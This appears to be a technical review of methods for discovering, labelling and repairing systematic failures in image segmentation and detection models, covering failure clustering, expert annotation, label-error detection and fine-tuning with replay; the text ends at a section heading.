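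The other dataset, ACDC, contains driving scenes in fog, snow, rain and darkness. The evaluators found no systematic errors there, which is surprising because the networks confuse snow with people. Since there were no real groups to find, accuracy on ACDC measures only how rarely the method raised a false alarm. Some of the figures also suggest very small samples. For example, 57.14% is four out of seven.

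The method's biggest gap is that it can't find pedestrians labelled as road, because it starts from regions that the target model labelled as a person. The study covers only false detections of people and bicycles, in patches of at least 60 × 60 pixels in the main results. For a driving system, missed pedestrians matter more than false detections. Singh and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the model on the groups, so the study gives no evidence that the groups help with repair.

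### Language models that propose the causes

Recent methods often propose possible causes before they group any images. *HiBug2* (2025) starts with attributes such as colour or occlusion and looks for combinations on which the model does badly. It reports that classifiers' performance fell by up to 64.6% on unseen groups where the method had predicted they would do badly.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes possible weaknesses in full phrases, because a set of tags can't express "a dumpster that looks like a truck" or show which object hides another. A language model lists reasons why the task might be hard, and a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) adds patterns from the data. The vision-language model then estimates the probability that each phrase applies to each object. If a phrase describes a real weakness, objects that fit it better should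 fail more often, so the method keeps only phrases for which the error rate rises with this probability. In the paper's examples, the dumpster phrase passed this test, but "very distant cars" didn't because the errors showed no consistent trend.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 42 types of error, half for detection and half for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. The types are much more specific than a wrong class or a poor boundary, so a team can tell fairly precisely from each one which images to collect. Examples include a laptop's keyboard merged with its body, a tie whose edge was lost against similar colours, and a sliced orange only partly outlined because its shape had changed.

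The score for each type is the share of the method's ten best matches that belong to it. On the detection types, GH-ESD averaged 0.73, against 0.63 for *HiBug2*. On the segmentation types it averaged 0.81, with no competing method for comparison. It failed completely on surfboards that a model missed because they lay on land. These scores probably overstate the method's performance on real models, because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined types with the correct answer. A real model also makes many errors that belong to no group, and a search has to separate these from the errors that do.

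Most of the success came from the language model's general knowledge. Its proposals alone scored 0.62, the patterns from the data alone scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73. A language model can therefore do some of the guessing that a human expert would otherwise do, at least for everyday objects.

The researchers also tried to fix a detector's errors on bicycles partly hidden by a person. Fine-tuning the detector on all training images with bicycles raised its average precision for bicycles, the usual detection score, from 27.2 to 28.6. A version that gave the hidden bicycles more weight reached 33.6, but it also used a learning rate five times higher, which may explain part of the gain. The score covers all bicycles, so it doesn't show how much detection of the hidden ones improved.

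### What people conclude from the groups

A group helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Johnson and colleagues tested this with fifteen computer science students and a classifier that identifies everyday objects in photographs. For each of five objects (airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli), they produced four groups of images with each of three methods: Domino, a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and a baseline that picked misclassified images at random. Each student saw 20 images from each of 12 groups and wrote down where the model seemed to do badly. The students didn't know which method had made each group.

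The researchers then looked for new photographs that fitted each description and measured the gap. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions, and could score only those.

| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random misclassified images | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

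Both algorithms significantly beat the baseline on the number of images that fitted the descriptions, but only Domino significantly beat it on the share of descriptions that were correct. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a team that acted on those would have collected the wrong images.

It also didn't help if the group looked convincing. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. This probably happens because the algorithms favour errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all giraffes, and also misses 60 of the 200 giraffes that stand behind trees, which is again 30%. An algorithm can fill a group with 20 of those 60. Every image then shows a giraffe behind trees and every prediction is wrong, but trees have nothing to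 do with it. *CB-SLICE* (2026) builds its groups from errors alone, which helped it recover known groups on benchmarks, but users would need to guard against the same mistake. (It also works only on networks that first predict named concepts and then derive the class from them.)

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed. Several students asked to see more than the 20 images shown, and one wanted to retrieve others to check a description.

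### A person leads the search

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that lets a person direct this kind of check from the start. It tests models that classify images, detect objects or write captions. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images. The tool runs the target model on them, and the user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search blends the topic's embedding with those of up to three marked images, mostly failures, so the results move towards what the failures have in common. A small classifier trained on the user's marks puts likely failures at the top of the page. When a topic stops turning up failures, the language model GPT-3 suggests new ones based on the topics that produced many.

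The tool chooses those earlier images with a probability proportional to 1 + s for a failure and 1 − s for a success, where s is the target model's confidence. A wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.98 gets a weight of 1.98, while a correct one with a confidence of 0.90 gets 0.10. Once the user has found a first confident error, the search therefore moves towards others, which entropy-based selection ranks near the bottom.

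Forty people with graduate-level training or equivalent tested strong models in two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with the full tool and one with a plain search. They found almost twice as many failures with the full tool. A topic counted as a bug once it had produced 8 or 10 failures, depending on the task. With the full tool, 28 of the 40 found at least one bug, compared with 16 with the plain search, and 12 found two or more, compared with one. For example, users discovered that the strong ImageNet classifier ViT-H/14 predicts microwaves in images of kitchen counters that have none, and that a commercial detector misses stop signs partly covered by snow.

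Gao and colleagues also compared the tool with Domino on six ImageNet classes. Each method supplied 30 topics, and the researchers measured how often the models failed on up to 50 new images per topic.

| Source of the topics | Failures, ViT-H/14 | Failures, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two captioning methods | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
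| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Users tested only ViT-H/14, but their topics were hard for the weaker ResNet-50 too. The table leaves out Domino's nonsensical descriptions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which made up 62% of its descriptions with one captioning method and 33% with the other.

Domino's result here is much worse than the 73% it achieved with the students, probably because of the data. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and ViT-H/14 got about 11% of them wrong in these classes, or roughly six per class. Domino had to form five groups from those six errors. In the student study, the model was weaker and the researchers had set aside 75% of a large dataset for the search. Grouping needs many errors, so it fits a strong model poorly unless a team first collects failures from a large pool. The comparison also favours AdaVision because the new test images came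 from the same web collection that its users had searched, with the same embeddings.

### Repairing the groups that users found

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of the 30 AdaVision topics. They fine-tuned a second copy on 600 images retrieved by class name alone. The repair study lacked a similar control, a copy trained on ordinary web images. The table shows accuracy in percent.

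| Test images | Before | After class-name images | After AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 30 topics, new images from LAION-5B | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Same 30 topics, images from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| 12 other hard topics, same six classes | 61.0 | 65.6 | 74.7 |
| 19 similar-looking topics with other labels | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
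| Five shifted test sets, same six classes | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Five shifted test sets, all classes | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.2 |

The repair clearly worked on new images from the groups. It also worked on Google's images, so it didn't depend on the web collection used for the search. It even helped on topics that weren't used in training, such as curling brooms on ice, where training on AdaVision images added 13.7 points, compared with 4.6 for class-name images.

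Much of the gain didn't require finding failures, however. On the same 30 topics, class-name images alone added 9.9 of the 18.6 points. On the shifted test sets, which include sketches, artistic renderings and photographs that fool classifiers, they added 4.1 of the 6.0 points for the six classes. They did better than the AdaVision images on one of the five sets, ImageNet V2, by 71.7% to 69.4%. A team should compare its repaired model with a copy trained on ordinary images of the same classes, or it will credit the search for failures with gains that ordinary images would also have produced.

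The 19 similar-looking topics test whether the repair caused new errors. The model had often labelled lemon tea as consommé, so after the repair it might have labelled consommé as lemon. Accuracy on these topics didn't fall. (The paper's appendix gives the repaired model's accuracy as 91.2 instead of 91.9, which doesn't change the conclusion.) But the experiment covered one classifier, six classes and one round, and the researchers warn that smaller models may forget more.

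This kind of repair takes more work in segmentation because someone has to draw each mask. In classification, the topic supplies the correct label, so a photograph of a banana on a kitchen counter is ready for training. At the repair study's 135 seconds per image, 600 masks would take 22.5 hours. The search also works less well outside everyday photographs. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may be unsuitable for medical or satellite images, and that CLIP probably performs poorly on them.

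### Combining people and clustering

People who lead the search know which errors matter. Someone who works on driving systems will think of stop signs in snow, and can ignore errors with no practical consequence. But people look where they expect trouble. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) argues that human biases limit which failures such searches find, and trains a model to search instead. Clustering covers every image it is given, so it can find a group that nobody would have thought to search for, like the snow that looked like people. Many of its groups, though, have no common cause, or have an apparent cause that turns out to be wrong.

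It works best to select failures from a large pool by disagreement first, then cluster them and have experts write down a possible cause for each group. People often interpret the same group differently, so it is worth asking several experts and testing every distinct explanation. Each test needs new images that fit the explanation, including images on which the model succeeds.

This check needs few images when failures are rare. If the target model fails on one image in 200 and a description is unrelated to the failures, 40 new images matching it will contain two or more failures less than 2% of the time. Screening them at 7 seconds each takes under five minutes. Two failures are therefore good evidence that the model fails unusually often on images matching the description, provided the new images come from the same pool. If they come from another source, the team should first measure the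 failure rate on ordinary images of the class from that source, since it may differ. If a team tests 50 descriptions, about one may pass by luck, so the team should check each passing description on a second set of 40 images before anyone draws masks for its images.

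## Expert screening and labelling of the selected images

Most of the work of repairing a model comes after the images are selected, when people review and label them. Judging a prediction takes seconds, while drawing a mask can take minutes or hours, so it saves time to ask the quick questions first and stop as soon as one of them rules an image out. Mistakes at this stage are also more serious than mistakes in selection, because a wrong label trains the model on an error, while a badly chosen image only wastes a reviewer's time.

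### Five decisions

| Question | What the reviewer records | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image in scope? | Yes, or the reason it isn't | The image leaves the review |
| Is the prediction bad? | A rating, or accept/reject | The image stays on file as a success |
| Can a person tell the correct answer? | Yes, no, or only for part of the image | A second reviewer looks at it |
| Does the error fit a known kind? | Wrong class, boundary, missed object or unknown object, plus any suspected cause | The reviewer describes it in words |
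| Is a full mask worth its cost? | The kind of label chosen and the time it took | The reviewer gives points or a box |

Images removed early in screening are still worth recording, because out-of-scope images may show that a class is missing, and images the model handled correctly help to test a suspected cause of failure.

In the repair study, the students discussed ambiguous cases after drawing the masks. Checking first whether a person can tell the correct answer avoids unnecessary drawing when the image is too blurred or the class definitions leave the answer open. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mirror, which may or may not include its frame. Their annotators could reject a phrase that was too ambiguous to mark in the image.

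When the classes are fixed, a second reviewer can settle many of these cases. If the reviewers still disagree, the team can mark the disputed pixels as "ignore" to exclude them from training and scoring, as PASCAL VOC does with the band along object borders. The team should also report how many images it dropped. If 20 of the 100 worst-rated images have no clear answer, the repair covers only the other 80, and the model remains untested on some of its hardest images.

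The kind of error largely determines which label is worth collecting. If the model outlined a cow well but classified it as a horse, the expert only needs to name the correct class. If the boundary is wrong, the expert needs to draw a careful outline. Images set aside for testing always need a full mask, because IoU can't be computed from a few points.

### What each form of judgement provides

| Judgement | Work | What the team learns | Use in training |
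|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | About 7 seconds per image | How bad the prediction looks | None directly |
| Choice between two predictions | A look at both | Which is better | None directly |
| Accept or reject | A look at one mask | Whether the mask is good enough | Accepted masks can serve as labels |
| Point | One click | The class of one pixel | Yes, if the loss ignores unlabelled pixels |
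| Box | Perhaps a tenth of an outline | The class and rough position of an object | Yes, with a method that turns boxes into masks |
| Full mask | 135 seconds for a web photograph, 1.5 hours for a street scene | The class of every pixel | Yes |

The two times for masks differ by a factor of 40. The shorter comes from the repair study, and the longer is the figure usually quoted for Cityscapes, whose images show dozens of objects. A team should time its own annotators on ten images before planning a budget.

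Carion and colleagues had three annotators label every image and phrase in part of their benchmark, and used the results to estimate human performance. People scored 0.94 for judging whether the named object was in the image, on a correlation scale where 1 is a perfect match, and 77 out of 100 for finding and outlining the objects. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that yes-or-no answers are easier to reproduce than masks.

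But a single yes-or-no question can miss errors, because a reviewer who checks the outlines on the screen may not notice an object that has no outline. Carion and colleagues therefore ask first whether each mask is good and fits the phrase, and then whether every matching object has a mask.

A box can correct several errors at once if the model accepts it as an example. SAM 3 can take a box around one missed object and look for others like it. In a simulation, three such boxes raised its score 21.6 points above that of the text phrase alone and 2 points above that of perfect corrections to individual objects. The gains levelled off after four boxes because an example box can't improve a poor outline.

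### Clicking on the model's errors

A few well-chosen points can replace a full mask in training. In *iSAGE* (de Carvalho, de Carvalho Júnior and colleagues, 2026), a person sees the model's prediction laid over the image and clicks on pixels that are clearly wrong. Each click records a position and the correct class. The model trains only on the clicked pixels, and the person then looks for errors in its new predictions. Ambiguous pixels can wait for a later round or stay unlabelled. Because the network applies the same weights to every image, one click can improve many predictions.

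The researchers allowed at most one labelled pixel per class per image in each round, and ran a starting round and five correction rounds. On Vaihingen, a set of aerial photographs of a German town, this produced 29,052 labelled pixels, or 0.011% of the total. The model reached an mIoU of 76.78%, compared with 76.65% for the same network trained on full masks. On aerial photographs of Brasília, the model reached 74.79% with clicks, 76.93% with full masks, and 69.60% with the same number of randomly chosen pixels as clicks.

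The Vaihingen experiments also tested selecting pixels by entropy. When the most uncertain pixel of each predicted class received its correct label, the model reached 66.38%, no better than with random pixels (66.60%). Labelling 100 times as many uncertain pixels raised this only to 67.85%. The researchers attribute this to errors the model makes confidently, which entropy misses but a person looking at the photograph can often see.

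The annotators had tools that highlighted misclassified areas. If those tools relied on the existing masks, a team without masks would find fewer errors. The tie between clicks and full masks on Vaihingen may partly reflect flaws in the masks, since their boundaries are inconsistent between tiles and clicks avoid boundaries.

Point labels reduce annotation time much less than they reduce the number of labelled pixels. The Vaihingen annotators placed about 29 clicks on each of 1,000 tiles. If a click takes three seconds, that is 24 hours, and looking at each tile for 7 seconds in each of six rounds adds almost 12. Full masks for 1,000 web photographs would take 37.5 hours at the repair study's pace, so points might save almost no time on simple images. Full masks for 1,000 street scenes, at 1.5 hours each, would take 1,500 hours, and points would save nearly all of that time.

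The clicks help most with small, varied objects. In separate tests for each class in Brasília, five rounds of correction raised the IoU from 27% to 74% for cars and from 78% to 88% for vegetation and other permeable ground.

### Experts or trained annotators

Graduate students could review the repair study's photographs because they show things almost anyone can recognise, such as cows. De Carvalho and colleagues recommend using experts where class membership depends on conventions that other people can't apply consistently, and give aerial imagery, medicine and industrial inspection as examples.

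Clear class definitions can matter as much as expertise. Rottmann and Reese (2022), in *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning*, checked labels in several public datasets by eye. They found no class descriptions for ADE20K and had to infer what each class meant from existing labels. They regularly could not tell whether a label was wrong, even though the images show everyday scenes.

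In a medical team, trained annotators can remove unusable scans and spot masks that are off the organ. The expert then decides whether the image shows enough to determine the correct label and where a tumour ends. In the repair study's first round, this split would have left the expert with 100 images instead of 1,843. Annotators may accept predictions with errors they aren't trained to see, so the expert should also screen a random sample of the predictions they accepted.

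Experts are probably most needed for finding missed objects. When Carion and colleagues moved to new kinds of images, their software for judging outlines worked without further training, but their software for detecting missing objects needed new human-labelled examples from each domain. People may differ from software here, but judging a visible outline plausibly takes less specialist knowledge than knowing what else should be there.

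### When a disputed boundary looks like a failure

Suppose one expert outlines a round lesion as 10 pixels wide, and another places the edge two pixels further out on every side. Their masks have a Dice score of 0.68. *Evolving Error States* counted a training image as a failure below 0.7, so a model that reproduced the first expert's mask exactly would fail when scored against the second's. Fine-tuning on the second mask would then teach the model one person's habit. Like other boundary errors, this problem is worst for small structures.

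Medical masks are especially inconsistent, because experts differ from one another and the same expert may draw a different outline on another day. Rottmann and Reese therefore limited their method to settings in which such differences are small. Everyday images have the same problem. In the test with three annotators, SAM 3 scored 66 out of 100 on finding and outlining objects, while people scored 77. People lost some of the remaining 23 points through mistakes and some through fair differences of interpretation, but the score doesn't show how many points each accounts for.

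Carion and colleagues compare each prediction with all three human answers and keep the best score. This avoids penalising a reasonable interpretation, but it gives the model three chances to match. Under a stricter rule, two experts independently outline the same 20 images, and a prediction counts as a failure only if it is further from both experts' outlines than those outlines are from each other. For the lesion above, a prediction with a Dice score of 0.75 against each expert would not count as a failure.

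A low score can also mean that the human label is in the wrong place. *Segmenting infant brains across magnetic fields* (Zalevskyi, Bulut et al., 2025) used scans from a portable, low-field MRI scanner. The dataset's organisers had drawn the reference masks on sharper scans of the same infants, and some masks shifted when they were transferred to the low-field scans. In two examples, the model's Dice scores were only 0.53 and 0.57, although its outlines fitted the scan better than the reference did. The researchers then inspected the training data and found misaligned masks in at least 23 of 79 cases. Selecting failures by Dice score alone would have picked many of these cases, and training on them would have taught the model to repeat the shift.

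Training on the misaligned cases alone gave clearly worse results, but removing them from the full set improved the combined score in only three of six configurations, probably because the model lost over a quarter of its examples. Redrawing the misaligned masks would keep the images but take more expert time.

### Correcting a proposed mask

Annotators can draw a mask from scratch or correct one proposed by a model. Correcting is faster when the proposed mask is nearly right, but the images selected for review are those the target model handles badly, so its mask is often a poor starting point. When an image was chosen because two models disagree, the competing model's mask may be much better.

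A proposal can also influence the annotator who corrects it. An annotator who would have drawn the lesion 14 pixels wide may accept a plausible outline 10 pixels wide. The model that proposed the outline then scores 1.0 on that image instead of 0.68, and its boundary error goes unrecorded. Objects missing from the proposal are even easier to overlook, because there is no outline on the screen to correct.

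Some pipelines make this influence unavoidable. *A²LC* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) starts from masks produced by Grounded SAM, a version of SAM that takes class names. Annotators give only the correct class of each mask, so the outline stays as the model drew it. Part of SAM 3's benchmark has a related weakness, since a model made some of its test masks by prompting SAM 2 with boxes. A system that draws edges like SAM 2 could score well on those masks even where SAM 2 is wrong.

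Experiments with simulated annotators can't measure how much a proposal biases a human annotator. Jeon and colleagues compared eleven ways of choosing masks to correct on Cityscapes, with a budget of 50,000 corrections for each, which would have been impractical by hand. They probably took the answers from the benchmark's labels, which stay the same whatever the proposal suggests. This kind of simulation also leaves out hesitation and tiredness.

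A team can measure how much model proposals bias annotators with about 40 images. Each annotator draws masks from scratch for half of the images and corrects proposals for the other half, and a second group does the reverse. If corrected masks have an average Dice score of 0.93 against the proposal and masks drawn from scratch have 0.85, seeing the proposal makes annotators' masks more like it. The team can also plant a few errors in the proposals, such as a deleted object or an edge shifted by three pixels, and count how many remain after correction. Until a team has done this, it should use correction only for training images and have people who haven't seen any prediction draw the test masks.

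### Catching errors in the labels

The simplest check is for annotators to review one another's masks, as the students in the repair study did. At 7 seconds per mask, reviewing 100 new masks takes about 12 minutes, so the team can check them all. Automatic scores become useful when there are thousands of labels to check, including the old training data used for fine-tuning and the benchmark labels used to count failures.

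Rottmann and Reese introduced a method for finding errors in segmentation labels. Their network predicts masks for images it hasn't trained on. A second, smaller classifier estimates how likely each connected region of the prediction is to be correct, based on the region's shape and the network's uncertainty. A region becomes a candidate for review if it is probably correct but the human label has nothing of that class there. The researchers inspected the 200 strongest candidates in each dataset and confirmed an error only when they had no doubt.

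| Images searched | Confirmed errors among 200 candidates |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 115 |
| Cityscapes, validation | 106 |
| PASCAL VOC, validation | 95 |
| COCO-Stuff, validation | 134 |
| ADE20K, validation | 110 (104 in the paper's text) |

Usually, more than half of the candidates were real errors, even in benchmarks that researchers have used for years. To see how many errors the method misses, Rottmann and Reese deleted 166 objects from Cityscapes labels. With one strong network, the method found 86 of them among 147 candidates. Checking every region where the network predicted an object that the label lacked would have found 128, but would have meant reviewing 1,933 candidates. The method can't find an object that both the network and the annotator missed, and it isn't designed to find badly drawn edges.

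Lad and Mueller (2023), in *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model*, proposed a simpler score that needs only a model's probabilities. For each pixel, s is the probability that the model gives to the class in the human label. The score for the image is a weighted average that emphasises the lowest values:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, e^{(1-s_i)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{(1-s_i)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.1$$

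For example, image 1 might have a correct label, with s at 0.95 except on the 10% of pixels along edges, where it is 0.7. In image 2, the annotator missed a car covering 2% of the image, so s is 0.02 on the car and 0.97 elsewhere.

| | Ordinary average of s | Weighted score S |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1, correct label | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Image 2, overlooked car | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The ordinary average ranks the correct label as the worse one, while the weighted score puts the overlooked car first. But the weighting is sensitive to noise. If one pixel in 10,000 had an s of 0.02 and the rest had 0.97, the score would drop to 0.43, and the image would rank ahead of image 1 for review.

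Lad and Mueller tested the score on computer-generated street scenes after damaging the labels of 20% to 30% of the images. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores roughly the share of damaged images. The area was about 0.88 for deleted masks and 0.996 for swapped classes, but only 0.46 to 0.55 for masks with altered edges, depending on the network. Nearly all of the 100 lowest-scoring images had an error when masks were deleted, compared with about 60 or 46, depending on the network, when edges were altered. Real errors are usually rarer than one image in five, so precision would be lower in practice. Lad and Mueller also found overlooked roads and cars in Cityscapes, but showed these only as examples.

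Both checks have a weakness on new failure cases because they treat strong disagreement between model and label as a sign of a bad label, and a confident model failure produces the same disagreement. If the target model does the checking, it will flag correct labels on the images it gets most wrong. A differently trained model is a better checker, and a person should always look at the image before changing a label.

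Jeon and colleagues let software change the labels. In each round, annotators correct the class of selected masks, and a small network trains on these corrections. The network then relabels similar masks that nobody has checked, provided its confidence is at least 99% and neither the old nor the new class is among the rarest.

| | Masks relabelled automatically | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
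| Cityscapes | 22,105 | 19% | 61% |
| PASCAL VOC | 1,629 | 5% | 82% |

This is a large improvement on the starting labels, and it raised the final model's score. But a network that was 99% confident was wrong on 39% of the Cityscapes masks. Labels of that quality aren't good enough for a repair set of 100 carefully drawn masks. The method suits a team that starts with thousands of poor machine-made labels and can't check most of them.

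### Trained verifiers in SAM 3's data engine

The largest example of this division of labour is the system Meta used to produce SAM 3's training data. For each image, one model proposes phrases and another draws masks for the objects they describe. The masks then go through the two checks described above, one for quality and one for missing objects. When an image-phrase pair fails the second check, a person adds, removes or edits masks.

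People did all the checking at first and produced 4.3 million labelled image-phrase pairs. Carion and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.2, on the accept and reject decisions so that it could do both checks, which let people concentrate on the hard cases. In this second phase, they added 122 million pairs and retrained SAM 3 six times.

The trained verifiers reportedly had near-human accuracy and roughly doubled throughput compared with human checking. If the software's running time is negligible, this means checking had accounted for about half of the human work. People still have to do the other half, correcting masks by hand.

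The verifiers improved results in two experiments. In the first, replacing SAM 3's judgement of whether an object was present with theirs raised the model's combined score from 54.0 to 61.2, and removing masks they rejected raised it to 62.3. People scored 72.8, so the verifiers closed almost half of the gap. In the second, the researchers kept all food and drink images out of training, then added them with labels of different quality. SAM 3's unchecked masks helped only a little, while masks checked by the verifiers eventually helped about as much as masks that people had also worked on.

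Some errors would still pass such a filter. Rejecting bad masks improved the score by only 1.1 points, and a verifier can't redraw an edge, so slightly inaccurate outlines probably get through. The filter may also overlook missed objects in unfamiliar images, because the check for them needed new human examples in each domain. The verifiers and SAM 3 also learned from the same early human decisions, so a mistake that annotators made consistently could affect both.

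Suppose the proposed masks are wrong for 1,000 of 10,000 images, and a verifier passes 90% of the good masks and 5% of the bad ones. People then check the 1,850 images it rejects instead of all 10,000, and 50 of the 8,150 passed masks (0.6%) are wrong. Scattered errors may be harmless, but if all 50 are on cars seen from above, the model learns the same mistake from 50 examples that no reviewer has checked.

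If a random sample of 300 passed labels contains no errors, the error rate among all passed labels is probably below 1%. But a sample of that size would entirely miss a group of 50 errors among 8,150 labels about one time in six. A team that wants to catch such groups should also have people review the images where a differently trained model disagrees with the passed label.

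## Fine-tuning on reviewed failures

After the review, a team typically has a hundred or so images that the target model got wrong, now with correct masks. Training on these images alone can ruin a strong model, even if it already handles other images well, because nothing in the training preserves its predictions on them. The damage depends on which images are in the training mix, how large the training steps are, and which weights can change.

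### Why failures alone can damage a strong model

A model with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. Suppose it predicts w₁ for an ordinary image, where the correct output is 1, and w₁ + w₂ for a failure case, where the correct output is 0.

| Training on | w₁ | w₂ | Ordinary image (should be 1) | Failure case (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The failure alone | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
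| Both images | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both weights affect the failure's prediction equally, so training on the failure alone lowers them equally until they sum to 0. By then the ordinary image's prediction has fallen to 0.5. Some weights fit both images, but training reaches them only if it also includes the ordinary image. Even a small share of ordinary images is enough, though training then takes longer.

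Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Data Efficiency and Transfer Robustness in Biomedical Image Segmentation*, measured an extreme case of forgetting in Cellpose, a network that outlines individual cells in microscope images. They trained it on 540 images of many cell types, then fine-tuned it on 37 images of stained tissue with a high learning rate and no protection against forgetting. Its IoU on the original kinds of image fell from 0.771 to 0.047. In *Frozen in Time* (2026), five passes of fine-tuning were enough to leave a model of physical simulations with errors 4.6 to 14.6 times as large on some of its earlier datasets.

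Those models were moved to a new kind of data, whereas *RECALL* (2026) is closer to a repair, because its new data came from recovery attempts by a robot-control model. Fine-tuning on the new recordings alone made the robot lose the ability to do tasks it had already mastered. With the old recordings mixed in, it succeeded 95.6% of the time on those tasks and 49.2% on the tasks the researchers had collected new data for.

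Failures also have an unusual class balance. Suppose cows and horses are equally common in the original data, but 90 of the reviewed failures are horses the model labelled as cows and ten are the reverse. A model trained on these alone learns that horses are nine times as common as cows. For a distant animal that could equally be either, it gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, so it tends to mistake cows for horses instead of horses for cows. A similar shift can happen between objects and background if the failures show mostly objects.

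A network with millions of weights can memorise a hundred unusual photographs. It may learn to recognise one car seen from above by the distinctive fence behind it, which doesn't help with the next car seen from above.

Not every model suffers from training on failures alone. In *How Good Are We?*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three nucleus segmentation networks on patches of kidney tissue. They trained on 198 patches that all three networks had segmented badly and pathologists then labelled, on 11,807 pairs of patches and pseudo-labels from predictions that people had rated good, or on both sets. The table gives F1 scores on 185 other patches. F1 has the same formula as the Dice score but counts nuclei instead of pixels, and a predicted nucleus is correct if its IoU with the real one is at least 0.5.

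| Fine-tuned on | Cellpose | StarDist | CellViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.675 | 0.738 | 0.784 |
| 198 failures | 0.581 | 0.823 | 0.786 |
| 11,807 pseudo-labelled pairs | 0.753 | 0.794 | 0.779 |
| Both | 0.735 | 0.818 | 0.795 |

Training on failures alone gave StarDist its best score, barely changed CellViT, and made Cellpose worse. Cellpose found only 47% of the nuclei, down from 67%, although a larger share of the objects it outlined were real nuclei. The researchers suggest that Cellpose needs the easier patches to keep what it had learned. But they also trained it on the failures with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the rate they used whenever they included pseudo-labelled patches. The high rate could account for much of the decline.

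### The usual protections

Mixing in earlier data, often called replay, is the most direct protection against forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), which deals with language models, calls it the most effective. Zhao and Chen repeated their experiment with different amounts of the original data mixed in. The second column is a rough estimate based on the number of patches in each dataset.

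| Original data replayed | Share of the mixture | IoU, original images | IoU, tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.047 | 0.692 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.590 | 0.696 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.762 | 0.673 |
| 100% | 77% | 0.765 | 0.310 |

Replaying 5% restored most of the old performance without hurting the new task. Zhao and Chen conclude from the last row that too much replay can harm the new task, but a single failed training run is a more likely explanation. The 0.310 in that row is worse than the 0.358 that the network scored on tissue before any fine-tuning, and a network trained on both datasets together scored 0.688.

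A team fine-tuning a model from public weights may not have the original training data to replay. It can instead run the original model on ordinary images, have people accept the good predictions, and replay those as pseudo-labels. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that penalising changes in the model's output probabilities on replayed data reduced forgetting more than training on that data in the usual way. For segmentation, this would mean adding a loss term that penalises differences between each pixel's probabilities and those of the original model.

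A small learning rate limits how far the weights move. A strong model starts near a minimum of its original training loss, where the slope is almost flat, so that loss rises roughly with the square of the distance moved. The loss on the failures starts on a steep slope, so it falls roughly in proportion to the distance.

$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,d^2, \qquad \text{gain} \approx g\,d$$

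If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d, the loss on the failures falls by about gd and the loss on the old data rises by about hd²/2, where g is the slope of the new loss and h is the curvature of the old one. If g is 1 and h is 10, moving 0.1 lowers the loss on the failures by 0.10 and raises the loss on the old data by 0.05. Moving half as far lowers the first by 0.05 and raises the second by only 0.0125. The total distance also depends on the number of steps, so a small learning rate protects less if training runs for long. Replay weakens the conflict, and *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that it allows a high learning rate without much forgetting. Some methods limit forgetting by suppressing the examples that are hardest to learn, but those examples matter most when repairing a model.

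A team can also freeze some of the weights and train only the decoder or a small adapter, which is a set of extra weights that adjusts each layer's output. For a layer with a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix W, a common adapter replaces W with W + BA, where B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Training then changes 16,384 numbers instead of about a million, and deleting the adapter restores the original model. However, a decoder trained on a frozen encoder, like the extra output layers on a shared foundation model, can't separate objects that the frozen features don't distinguish.

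The last protection is to stop training at the right point, which takes two validation sets: ordinary images and reviewed failures held out of training. Suppose the scores develop like this:

| Passes through the data | mIoU, ordinary images | mIoU, held-out failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.789 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.788 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.785 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.779 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.765 | 0.35 |

The unrepaired model does best on ordinary images, while the model after 20 passes does best on the failures but has lost a full point on ordinary images. A team that decides in advance to accept a half-point loss on ordinary images would stop after 10 passes. The images used to decide when to stop training can't also serve as the final test.

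### Choosing how often training uses each image

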